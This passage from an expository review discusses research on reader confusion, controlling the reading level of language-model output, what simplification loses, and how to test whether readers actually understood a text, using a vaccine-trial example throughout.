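Among the more confused students, those who had heard a contradiction did more than twice as well as those who had heard two correct opinions (0.65 against 0.27). Lehman and Graesser take this as support for the theory. But 0.65, the highest figure in the table, is not far above the 0.57 for students who heard no contradiction and weren't very confused. Much of the contrast comes from the 0.27, which is consistent with 3 successes in 11 cases. The test of whether confusion changed the effect of contradictions narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.067), and there was no effect on studies that differed more from the originals.

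The 0.27 figure is interesting if it holds up. These students were confused even though both characters were right and agreed, so they may not have followed the discussion. Students who are lost don't know exactly which point to think about, as they would if they had noticed a contradiction.

*Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) describes other experiments, in which D'Mello and Graesser gave people an illustrated text about a device such as a cylinder lock, then told them about a fault, such as the key turning but the bolt not moving, and asked what caused it. People whose confusion at least partly cleared up understood the device better than those whose confusion didn't. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not assign people to resolve their confusion, and those who resolved it may already have been better at such problems.

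In *Not all confusion is productive*, Sullins, Console and colleagues randomly assigned 178 students to a physics lecture or to one of three versions designed to confuse them. Students in those three versions were given the answer after about four minutes of thinking. Those who had to explain why a physical set-up didn't behave as expected improved by 2.55 points on a 13-question test, compared with 0.82 after the lecture, an effect of 0.63 standard deviations. Students given conceptual questions improved by 1.32 points and those given calculation problems by 0.80, and neither gain differed reliably from the lecture's.

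The effect of 0.63 is probably an overestimate. Sullins and colleagues excluded everyone whose attention wandered for more than 5% of the video, and they compared the best version with the lecture only after seeing the averages. Their test of all four groups together gave p = 0.07 by a one-tailed calculation, but the ordinary calculation gives about 0.15.

### When confusion doesn't help

Across studies, confused learners do not reliably learn more. *Examining the Relationship Between Confusion and Learning* (McWeeney, Wong and Mills, 2021) combined 11 samples with 6,324 participants. The individual correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.55, and the overall estimate of 0.08 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Confusion may help learning when it is resolved and hurt it when it is not, so that the two effects cancel out in the average. But the average would also be near zero if confusion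 made no difference.

*More confusion and frustration, better learning* found that students who learned decimals by studying wrong solutions were more confused and frustrated than students who solved problems, as the researchers expected. But contrary to the prediction in the paper's title, the more confusion and frustration students experienced, the worse they did on both the immediate and later tests. The measure combined confusion with frustration, so it may mostly have identified students who were stuck.

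Karumbaiah, Andres and colleagues report in *The Implications of a Subtle Difference in the Calculation of Affect Dynamics* that studies in a range of settings have not found the transitions between emotions that D'Mello and Graesser's model predicts. They suggest that differences between classrooms and laboratories may be among the reasons.

Some of the methods would also be unacceptable outside an experiment. In one that Lehman describes, the tutor told students that correct answers were wrong. Researchers can correct this before the students go home, but a newspaper can't correct it for readers who have already closed the page. Exposure to false statements can increase people's later memory for misinformation (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023, *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*). A system can create similar confusion honestly by pointing out a real puzzle.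 For example, if 5% of vaccinated people fell ill, that would be 900 people, so why were there only 162 cases among unvaccinated people?

### Predicting which confusion will resolve

A tutor who sees a confused student can wait or step in. Lehman traces waiting to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought learners need time with a conflict before they will reflect on it, and stepping in to Vygotsky, whose approach would break the problem into smaller steps. Expert human tutors mostly stepped in, most often with direct instruction. Students said they wanted more information and feedback. In Lehman's own experiments, though, students learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept.

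The better policy depends on whether the student can make any further progress alone. According to Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser, students can get stuck because they have too little motivation, ability or support. A reader model that only predicts where people will be confused can't be used to separate useful confusion from confusion the student can't resolve.

In the puzzle about the 900 people, one reader who believes that 5% of the vaccinated fall ill will notice that the numbers clash and look again at what the 95% refers to. Another, who has never come across a comparison group, may decide that the newspaper made a mistake. Both would have answered 500 to the question about the town, so that answer doesn't lead the Rasch model to estimate different abilities for them. To tell them apart, the system also has to estimate the probability that a reader who is wrong now will get it right after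 a given hint and a few minutes' thought.

Tutoring software can learn how often confusion resolves from pupils' second attempts, if it records what help they got in between. Most of the simulated readers in the tests by Do and colleagues accepted any correction. A system that relied on such readers would predict that almost all confusion resolves, and would leave many real readers stuck.

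## Writing to the chosen level

Once a system has a target difficulty, it has to produce text at that level. Most research on this uses the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a scale of how well someone knows a language. Its six levels are A1, for beginners who can manage familiar everyday phrases, then A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, the most advanced. Many of these levels have word lists and grammar standards, so a program can check a text against them.

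Knowing a language is different from knowing a subject. A Japanese statistician who has just started learning English is at A1, but she knows what a placebo group is. Many native English speakers misread "95% effective".

### Shorter words or fewer assumed ideas

A writer can simplify a sentence about the vaccine trial by using shorter words or by assuming the reader knows less. The table shows a sentence from an imaginary press release rewritten both ways, with the Flesch–Kincaid grade of each version (counting numbers as they are read aloud).

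| Version | Text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In a placebo-controlled trial, the vaccine demonstrated 95% efficacy. | 18 |
| Shorter words | In a big test, the shot worked 95% of the time. | 4 |
| Fewer assumed ideas | Researchers vaccinated 18,000 volunteers and gave another 18,000 an injection containing no vaccine. Over the following months, 162 of the unvaccinated volunteers became ill, compared with 8 of the vaccinated volunteers. | 15 |

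The version with shorter words scores much better on the formula, but it is probably worse than the original because "worked 95% of the time" encourages the usual misreading. The last version still has long words and long sentences, but it supplies the comparison that most adults are missing. A ten-year-old needs both the shorter words and the comparison.

Most of the methods below aim for shorter words and simpler grammar, because a program can score these easily. A system that hits its CEFR target every time could still produce a confusing phrase such as "worked 95% of the time".

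### Asking for a level

The simplest method is to state the level in the prompt, often with a description of what such a reader can follow. This needs no further training, so it relies on what the model has already learned about writing for beginners or experts.

Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level then judged which level each answer suited. Across 400 questions, about 50% of GPT-4's answers matched the intended level, compared with about a third expected by chance. Raters placed most of the answers at high-school level. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected answers from the web, taking graduate-level ones from research papers and elementary ones from the Reddit forum Explain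 Like I'm Five. Of these, 79% matched their intended level.

In a second study, people with each level of education judged whether an answer told them something new that connected with what they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's answers suited readers about 20% less well than answers from the web. Physics graduates were the hardest to satisfy, and found GPT-4's graduate-level answer informative for only 19% of questions. This study used only GPT-4 answers that raters had already placed at the right level, which should have helped GPT-4.

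GPT-4 did change its vocabulary. The share of words outside a list of the 2,000 most common rose from 43% in elementary answers to 55% in graduate ones. But the average sentence grew only from 18 to 20 words, and the readability scores for all three levels were mostly between high school and college.

The comparison with the web answers is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose those answers to fit each level. They also tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with only a simple prompt and no examples, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to current models.

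Tests of newer models have found similar problems, although they measured different things. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked models to write for audiences from college students to senior researchers. On its information measure, GPT-5.1 scored 32% with these audiences and 51%, still close to chance, with a different set. Models distinguished between the lowest levels better than between the higher ones. On the jargon measure, GPT-5 mini scored 99% for the first step up in level and 69% for the last.

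Very easy text is also hard to get just by prompting a model. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) told several models to rewrite Wikipedia articles without leaving anything out, using only words at or below a given level, apart from names. At A1, only 45% of the content words in GPT-5.2's versions met the limit, compared with 20% in the original articles. Earlier research suggests that learners need to know 95% to 98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. That figure includes words like "the", which Jeong and colleagues didn't count, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Meeting the limit fully may also be impossible, since A1 vocabulary has no words for much of what an encyclopedia covers.

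Small models also have trouble writing for the youngest students. In *EduAdapt* (2025), GPT-4o scored how well answers suited different grade levels, and gave SmolLM 1.7B's answers an average of 0.43 for grades 1–2 and 0.53 for grades 3–5.

### Drift over a conversation

A model that starts at the right level may not stay there. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) simulated 360 Spanish lessons of nine turns each with four open models. In each lesson, the same model played both tutor and student, and the tutor's instructions set the level at A1, B1 or C1. The A1 tutors began with clearly simpler messages than the C1 tutors. As the conversations went on, messages at all levels tended to get longer and harder to read, and the differences between the levels shrank. The researchers call this pattern alignment drift.

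The simulated student was not told to write at a particular level, so the tutor may have been following the student. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. But *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) found the same drift when a 72-billion-parameter model talked to real learners of Japanese for six turns.

One likely explanation is that both the earlier messages and the instruction influence the next message. The instruction stays a few lines long while the conversation grows, and each message that is slightly too hard makes another hard one more likely. Xu and colleagues' simulated pupils also departed from their profiles more often after a conversation than without one.

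### Examples in the prompt

If earlier messages influence later ones, a developer can use them as examples. A prompt with examples ordinarily includes several sample conversations and labels only the last message of each with its level. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead labels every second message, including those in the current conversation. A separate program estimates the CEFR level of each of these messages, and the system inserts an instruction before the message as if someone had asked for that level. A message that came out too hard then serves as an example of a harder level rather than as the standard to follow.

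They tested this with an older Gemini model on English conversations. The error in the table is the average squared distance from the requested level, so an error of 1 means a typical miss of one CEFR level.

| What the prompt contained | Error |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1.62 |
| Instructions and eight sample conversations, with one label each | 0.66 |
| Labels throughout the current conversation, no samples | 0.82 |
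| Labels throughout the current conversation and four samples | 0.54 |

The typical miss therefore fell from about 1.3 levels to 0.7. More labels alone don't explain this, because the ordinary method did worse even with 100 labelled examples. However, the program that labelled the messages also scored the results, and it makes errors. The researchers had written the earlier messages in advance and deliberately varied their difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels prevent drift in a live conversation.

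### Training on graded texts

A developer with enough texts labelled by difficulty level can fine-tune a model on them. Training makes the model more likely to produce the words of each text when the prompt names that text's level. The model learns whatever the texts at a level have in common, whether or not those features make them easy to understand.

*Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) compared models trained on textbook dialogues with a model that had examples in its prompt. Both approaches kept to the chosen level about equally well, but the trained models produced better dialogue. A model trained with CEFR labels has only six difficulty settings. Training with measured features of the language instead gave finer control and a wider range of difficulty.

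*Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts* (2025) reports that, before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B produced text with similar Flesch–Kincaid grades whatever CEFR level the prompt requested. After fine-tuning, the grades of its simple sentences were clearly separate from the rest. But this grade was also the most important feature in the classifier that defined the levels. The model had learned the classifier's definition of easy, which may differ from what learners find easy.

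When graded texts are scarce, a model can generate its own. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) had a Russian model, YandexGPT, write up to seven simplified versions of each text. A difficulty predictor picked the version closest to the target level, and they trained the model on the selected versions. The share of outputs at the right level rose from 44% to 61% for science texts and from 60% to 69% for educational ones. Many of the outputs at the wrong level were at A2, the middle of the three target levels.

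### Training against a difficulty predictor

The method above throws away the failed versions, although they contain information too. Mustakova and Sorokin next used pairs of versions, one that the predictor preferred and one that it rejected. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to make the preferred version more probable relative to the rejected one. The best model hit the target level 87% of the time, by the predictor's ratings.

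This only works if the pairs steer the model towards the target level. In one experiment, the preferred version for B1 was always the hardest available, to stop the model from oversimplifying. The model learned to write text that was harder than B1, and its accuracy for B1 science texts fell from 74% to 10%. Including some pairs in which the rejected version was too hard raised it to 59%.

The predictor is also a weak way to evaluate a model it helped train. It was off by half a level on average when the researchers tested it, and they used it both to select the pairs and to score the results. It rated all of the best model's A1 texts as A1. When a person checked the grammar of 60 texts, 75% matched their target level, and the A1 science texts were on average more than half a level too hard. Sixty texts and one annotator are too few to establish the true figure, but the annotator's ratings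 differed most from the predictor's at A1.

Jeong and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of problem by rewarding several qualities at once. Their model writes eight versions of a text, and reinforcement learning makes the versions with above-average rewards more probable. The reward combines three scores:

- Vocabulary is the share of content words at or below the target level, compared with the share in the original.
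- Meaning depends on whether each original sentence implies its simplified version and the other way round. A sentence gets 1 point if both hold, half a point if one does, and 0 otherwise.
- Coherence is a larger model's rating of how natural the text is, with heavy penalties for repetitive template sentences. Without these, the model could collect vocabulary points by repeating a few easy phrases.

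After training, a model with only 4 billion parameters kept 67% of its content words within the limit at the two easiest English levels, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But training also lowered the small model's coherence score at these levels from 84 to 77. Its meaning score rose from 72 to 78, but the researchers calculated this with the same check they had used in training. They haven't tested the texts on learners.

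Catalan has no measure that can score a simplification without comparing it to human ones, so *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) had to base its reward on those comparisons. Training therefore still depended on the kind of data that reinforcement learning was supposed to replace.

### Steering each word

A system can also control difficulty while it generates the text, without changing the model. A method called FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) uses a small second model, which estimates from an unfinished sentence how likely it is to end up at the target level. The system combines this with the main model's probability for each candidate word:

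P(word | text so far, level) ∝ P(word | text so far) × P(level | text so far and word)

Suppose the text so far is "The vaccine is very", and the main model gives "effective" a probability of 0.8 and "good" a probability of 0.2. The small model estimates a 10% chance that the sentence will be at A1 level if the next word is "effective", and an 80% chance if it is "good". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 for "effective" and 0.16 for "good", so "good" becomes twice as likely, which makes the sentence easier to read but less specific.

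Jin and colleagues compared this with other methods that don't require training the main model. Six learners of Japanese, most of them beginners, held a six-turn conversation with each version of a chatbot. After every reply, they marked the words they didn't understand and reported whether they had understood the reply as a whole.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood |
|---|---|---|
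| Simple prompt | 39% | 17% |
| Detailed prompt with a sample dialogue and 100 known expressions | 58% | 11% |
| Five candidate replies, of which the system sends the easiest | 58% | 12% |
| Steering each word | 83% | 8% |

Steering also kept the difficulty stable over the six turns, probably because it acts on every new word, however long the conversation gets. Choosing among five finished replies fails whenever all of them are too hard.

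Only six learners took part, and their opinions of each chatbot varied widely. They reported how well they felt they understood, but no question tested whether they did. Steering also requires access to the main model's word probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models don't provide. If the small model has too much influence, the text stops being fluent.

The small model's ability to look ahead seems to matter. Jeong and colleagues tried a simpler form of steering that checked only the latest few words against a vocabulary list. It raised the share of suitable words from 72.6% to 74.2% in English and from 55.2% to 55.4% in Chinese.

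### What simplification leaves out

All of these methods can reach the target level by dropping content. Mustakova and Sorokin had three native speakers rate, from 1 to 5, how well simplified texts preserved the original's main content without changing or inventing facts. They also used a program to score how close each text's meaning was to the original's, with 1 meaning identical.

| Target level | Human rating, educational texts | Human rating, science texts | Similarity, educational texts | Similarity, science texts |
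|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4.87 | 4.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 4.87 | 4.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| A1 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The raters' scores barely fell from B1 to A2 but dropped by more than a point from A2 to A1. The average sentence shrank from about 18 words in the originals to 6 at A2 and 3.5 at A1. A sentence of three or four words has little room for a reason, a condition or an exception.

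In one science text, researchers took 500 photographs, but poor image quality limited what they could learn. The A2 version kept the number and the explanation. The A1 version replaced 500 with "many photos" and stated that the photos were bad and contained little information, without presenting the first as the reason for the second. Another text explained that builders packed apartment houses closely together because city land was expensive. At A1 this became "The city is expensive", with a separate sentence about the houses being close together. Each sentence is simple, but the reader can no longer tell why the houses are close together, and the first sentence makes a different claim from the original.

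Caveats are easy to lose in the same way. An account of the vaccine trial should mention that the researchers followed people for only several months, so the result doesn't show how long protection lasts. This caveat takes an extra clause or sentence, so a system under pressure to shorten the text will tend to drop it. The shortened text is easier to read, but it makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

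Simplified text can lose important meaning even when the model was trained with a reward for preserving it. Jeong and colleagues' model simplified an article about Julius Neubronner, a German apothecary who attached cameras to pigeons and also used the birds to deliver medicine. Both simplified versions replace "apothecary" with "man", so they no longer explain why he had medicine to deliver. In a Chinese article about Captain Cook's voyages, "predatory" became "taking things" in the version for near-beginners, which turns a serious accusation into a mild one.

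A simplified sentence that omits a detail still follows from the original, but the original no longer follows from it. Under their scoring rule, it therefore loses half a point, whether the missing detail is an inventor's profession or the maximum dose of a medicine. The system then averages the sentence scores, so a text with nine perfect sentences and one that reverses the original's meaning still scores 0.90.

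### One news story, many readers

A tutor can adjust the level after each answer, but a newspaper usually publishes one article for all its readers, who may include the ten-year-old, the adult and the statistician.

If the newspaper writes at a single level, it has to choose which readers to serve less well. If it wants readers with an ability of −1 on the Rasch scale to have a 90% chance of understanding the main point, the text's difficulty has to be about −3.2. A statistician with an ability of 4 would almost certainly understand this text, but it probably wouldn't include the margin of uncertainty she wants.

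A layered article puts the easiest account first and adds detail further down. It could open with the 162 and 8 cases, then explain why half the volunteers got a placebo, and leave the confidence interval and the absolute risk for a later section. The statistician can skip to the end. Many readers will see only the first layer, so it has to be accurate on its own. "Vaccinated people had 95% fewer illnesses in trial" comes much closer to this than "The vaccine is 95% effective", which readers can't interpret without the rest of the article. It is also short enough for a headline.

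Some newsrooms have long published separate, simpler versions of the news. The Swedish newspaper *8 Sidor* has appeared in easy Swedish since 1984. In 2012 Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, launched *News Web Easy* for foreign residents and children. Its articles used simple Japanese, defined difficult words and linked to the standard report, so readers could move on to the harder version when they wanted to.

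Language models make such versions much easier to produce. The model that Jeong and colleagues trained on Wikipedia also simplified articles from the news site Global Voices. But the benefit will differ between readers. In the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, simpler wording sped up second-language readers much more than native speakers. It may do little for a native speaker who is missing an idea the text relies on.

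The main objection to separate versions is that people may learn different facts. If one neighbour reads that 162 people fell ill without the vaccine and 8 with it, and another reads that the vaccine is very good, only the first can notice an error in someone else's figures. Separate versions are also harder to correct, because an editor who changes a number has to find every version that contains it or a conclusion based on it.

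The problem is worse if the system picks the version without telling the reader. Someone whose dialect led the system to underestimate her would get fewer facts than other people, and wouldn't know that a fuller version existed. Letting readers choose the version, and linking the versions to each other, would at least make the difference visible.

Before the system writes any versions, an editor can also list the facts that every version must contain. For the vaccine trial, the list might include the size of both groups, the number of cases in each and the length of the follow-up. A person or a program then checks each version against the list and rejects any that omits or contradicts a listed fact. This avoids the weakness of an average score, because a version fails if even one fact is missing.

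The list may not fit at the lowest levels. In Mustakova and Sorokin's ratings, nearly all the loss of content came between A2 and A1. Those ratings cover one model, one language and only 20 texts per level, but they suggest that a newsroom should try A2 first, and use A1 only for stories that still make sense at that length.

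## Finding out whether the reader understood

A newsroom can catch a missing number by checking each version of a story against a list of facts, but a reader may see every number and still misunderstand the story. To find out whether readers understood it, the newsroom needs evidence from them. Developers can use the same evidence to keep the reader model accurate. If the model predicts that adults will understand a headline and half of them don't, its estimate of difficulty is wrong.

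A reaction is only useful evidence if readers who understood show it more often than readers who didn't. In the earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing, a correct answer about the town raised the estimated probability that the reader understood from 0.40 to 0.75. Now suppose the system asks instead whether the explanation was clear, and that 85% of the readers who understood it and 80% of those who didn't say yes:

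P(understood, given "yes") = (0.40 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.34 / 0.82 ≈ 0.41

The estimate has barely moved, so the system might as well not have asked.

### From ratings to new cases

The table ranks six signals, roughly from least to most informative about comprehension. The last column describes an adult who believes that 5% of vaccinated people fall ill.

| Signal | What it can show | What this adult would probably do |
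|---|---|---|
| Rating | The feeling of understanding | Rate the headline as clear |
| Pauses and rereading | Where reading takes effort | Read at normal speed |
| Gaze and facial expression | Effort, and sometimes confusion | Look untroubled |
| Questions the reader asks | A gap the reader has noticed | Ask nothing |
| Explaining back | What the reader believes | Repeat "95% effective", or reveal the mistake |
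| A question about a new case | Whether the reader can use the idea | Answer 500 instead of 10 |

Ratings, pauses, facial expressions and the reader's own questions mostly depend on the reader noticing a problem. They may work for a child who has never heard of a placebo, because the child is likely to stop, frown or ask, but they don't work for an adult who is confidently wrong.

Having readers explain an idea back can reveal their exact mistake, for instance if the adult writes that 5 in every 100 vaccinated people will get ill. But people can also repeat an explanation they don't understand, as Yudkowsky's listener did with Bayes's theorem. The exercise may help readers even when it reveals little about what they understood. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) cites research in which people learned more by producing explanations than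 by receiving them.

A test case has to differ from those in the explanation, or the reader can simply remember the answer. If the explanation used the town of 10,000, the system could ask how many people would fall ill in a fully vaccinated town of 50,000 where 1% would fall ill without the vaccine. The right answer is 25. A reader who answers 2,500 has taken the 95% as a share of all vaccinated people, and one who answers 500 has left out the vaccine's effect.

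### Detecting confusion automatically

Test questions interrupt people, so developers have tried to detect confusion with cameras and eye-trackers. For *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild* (2015), Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues filmed students playing a physics game in a school computer lab. Their program used facial expressions and body movements to find the moments that observers had labelled as confusion. Given one moment with that label and one without, it rated the labelled moment as more likely to be confusion about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for delight was 87%. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015, but a program trained this way still learns to reproduce the observers' labels, and observers can't see whether a student has understood.

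Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of the paragraphs that confuse a reader and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If 10 paragraphs out of 100 confuse her, it flags 8 of those and 18 others, so about 70% of its alarms are false. A system that added an explanation after every alarm would mostly explain things she already knew. It would do better to ask her a question first.

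Reading speed has a similar problem. In the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, simpler wording sped up native speakers by about 12 milliseconds a word. That difference shows up in an average over hundreds of people but would be hard to detect in one person reading one paragraph. Some of the confusion a detector finds will also be productive, so removing it could make the reader learn less.

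### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand something until they have to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

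The illusion was weaker or absent for procedures, film plots and facts such as the capitals of countries. This is probably partly because most people have tried to name a capital and found out whether they could, but few have tried to explain how a lock works. As with the lock, newspaper readers find the phrase "95% effective" familiar but have never been asked to apply it.

### Why jargon can make a bad explanation satisfying

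Technical words can make an explanation more satisfying even when they don't help anyone understand it. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first, people read explanations that only restated what they were meant to explain, for example that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can produce visible light. Other versions added jargon about colliding "charged leptons", or used it in place of ordinary words. Two further experiments made the same changes to partial and complete explanations. The table shows how jargon changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks changes that Cruz and Lombrozo could not distinguish from zero.

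| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. The largest gain was 0.68 points, a little under 0.4 standard deviations of the individual ratings. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the technical words fill it. In a later experiment, people did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, without making them more satisfying.

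Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even when the words are made up. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced terms such as "hydrolysis" with invented ones such as "dryholysis", the jargon still raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points. In another experiment, they removed any remaining words that might have helped and presented the explanations as social media posts, and the gain was about 0.3 points.

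They tried two corrections, both borrowed from research on the illusion of explanatory depth:

- They asked people a follow-up question that only the complete explanation answered, such as how the chemicals from a scented candle change the way cells replicate. Among people who had read circular explanations, jargon's advantage in satisfaction shrank from about 0.95 points to 0.55.
- They asked people to write their own explanation. Jargon's advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Satisfaction with the jargon versions went down, and satisfaction with the plain versions went up slightly.

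Each correction therefore removed about half the effect. People who wrote an explanation also predicted how others would rate it. Most of those who had read jargon didn't use any in their own explanations. Before writing, this group's predictions were almost unrelated to the ratings other people later gave, with a correlation of 0.06. After writing, the correlation was 0.16, which is still very weak.

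All of these measures, including comprehensibility, are opinions. The experiments show that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation contains any information, but they don't show how much people understood or whether the corrections helped them understand more.

### Trials that tested comprehension

The largest trial of AI-simplified text is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a Gemini model to simplify 31 short texts, with the aim of keeping all of their content. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified version or both, and asked two five-option multiple-choice questions about each text. Nobody read texts from a field they had studied.

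People who could look at the text while answering got 44.3% of the questions right with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When people couldn't look back at the text, scores were up to 9 points lower, but the gain from simplification was about the same.

The gain depended heavily on the subject. It was 14.6 points for biomedical research articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was only 3.9, so the other two subjects, biology and literature or philosophy, must have averaged around −2 points, which is compatible with no effect in groups of this size. Yet readers of the simplified texts in these two subjects were significantly more confident in their answers. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

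Readers' answers improved most, by 38 points, on the question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The simplified text explained both terms, so it assumed less knowledge as well as using easier words. But it also changed the meaning by saying the disease was becoming more common, when the original called it "increasingly recognized". Doctors may recognise a disease more often without more people having it. Guidroz and colleagues had used an automatic check for distorted claims when refining the model's instructions, but it didn't prevent this change, and answers to the question about the lungs couldn't reveal it.

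Even with the simplified text in front of them, people got more than half of the questions wrong. They were paid survey participants with little reason to care about the material, so motivated readers might do better. The questions asked what the passage said, which is easier than applying it to a new case. Guidroz and colleagues tried open-ended questions in a pilot, but many answers were too short to use.

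*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested health summaries that adapt to the reader. Fifty people without medical training each read expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, each person asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on the conversation. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, and 13 did worse.

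This doesn't establish that personalised text is easier to understand. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and the conversation itself gave people extra time with the material. Only 50 of the 83 people who began the reading tasks finished them all. In a few of the cases where someone did much worse, the conversation had turned to speculation or moved away from the main findings.

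Participants also preferred the personalised summaries on all nine qualities they rated, including how well the text matched their level of knowledge. But people's ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores, with no correlation larger than 0.08 in either direction. The sample is small, and many people had perfect scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. However, Chan and colleagues cite a larger study by Guo and colleagues (2025), in which people rated summaries by language models and human writers similarly but understood the human ones better.

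The choice of questions can affect the result too. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested summaries of court opinions by asking which area of law a case belonged to and which way the court had decided. A reader could get both right without following the court's reasoning. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025) found that simplifying health information made listeners' answers more accurate, as it had for readers in an earlier study. The paper raises the possibility that simplification helps people answer questions about specific details but removes context they need for more general ones.

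In tutoring, a system can improve students' work without improving what they can do alone. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got 48% higher marks on practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, but they didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam. Judged by practice marks alone, both versions would have seemed to teach well.

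### Correcting a misreading in conversation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that when a test question reveals a reader's mistake, giving the right information often isn't enough to correct it. They studied people reading explanations of an AI system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One type of explanation shows how much each factor, such as the share of payments made on time, raised or lowered an applicant's score. Another plots how the score would change if one factor changed.

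All nine people interviewed read the curves correctly, but they also tried to work out from them which factor had mattered most. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important factor, but a curve shows what would happen if the factor changed, not how much it contributed to the current score. The researchers then gave people the explanation that did show importance, first in a dashboard and later through a chatbot. Several people kept their original interpretation, and some took the new explanation as confirmation of it.

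The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that deals with the misreading first. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know from their question.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using a prepared description of what each type of explanation does and doesn't show.
3. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not.
4. It then shows an explanation that does answer the question.

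Xuan and colleagues tested this on 316 people. One group saw only the explanations, one used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and one used the full version. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. Six of the ten questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

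| Type of explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot explains the limit | Chatbot also supplies the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each factor contributed | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for each factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full version of the chatbot also improved people's answers to the questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 points for both types, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. The trial had no group that received the right explanation without the correction, so the only evidence that this fails comes from the nine interviews. The researchers also used the mistakes from those interviews to write the chatbot's descriptions, so it may do worse with mistakes that its developers haven't anticipated.

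The same method would work for the reader who answers 500. Telling her that the correct answer is 10 doesn't correct her belief about the 95%. The system should explain that the 95% in the headline compares vaccinated people with people who didn't get the vaccine, so it doesn't mean that 5% of vaccinated people fall ill. It can then give her the 162 and 8 cases and ask about the town of 50,000.

The full version of the chatbot more than doubled people's success on the unanswerable questions, but it didn't significantly change how easy they thought the explanations were to understand. For one type of explanation, people who had learned only about its limits understood it better than people who had used no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed.

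### Training on satisfaction

These results matter most when developers use readers' reactions to train the system. Suppose it writes two explanations of the vaccine result:

- Version A: "The vaccine is 95% effective because it induces high titres of neutralising antibodies."
- Version B: "In two groups of 18,000 people, 162 fell ill without the vaccine and 8 with it. The trial lasted several months, so it can't show how long the protection lasts."

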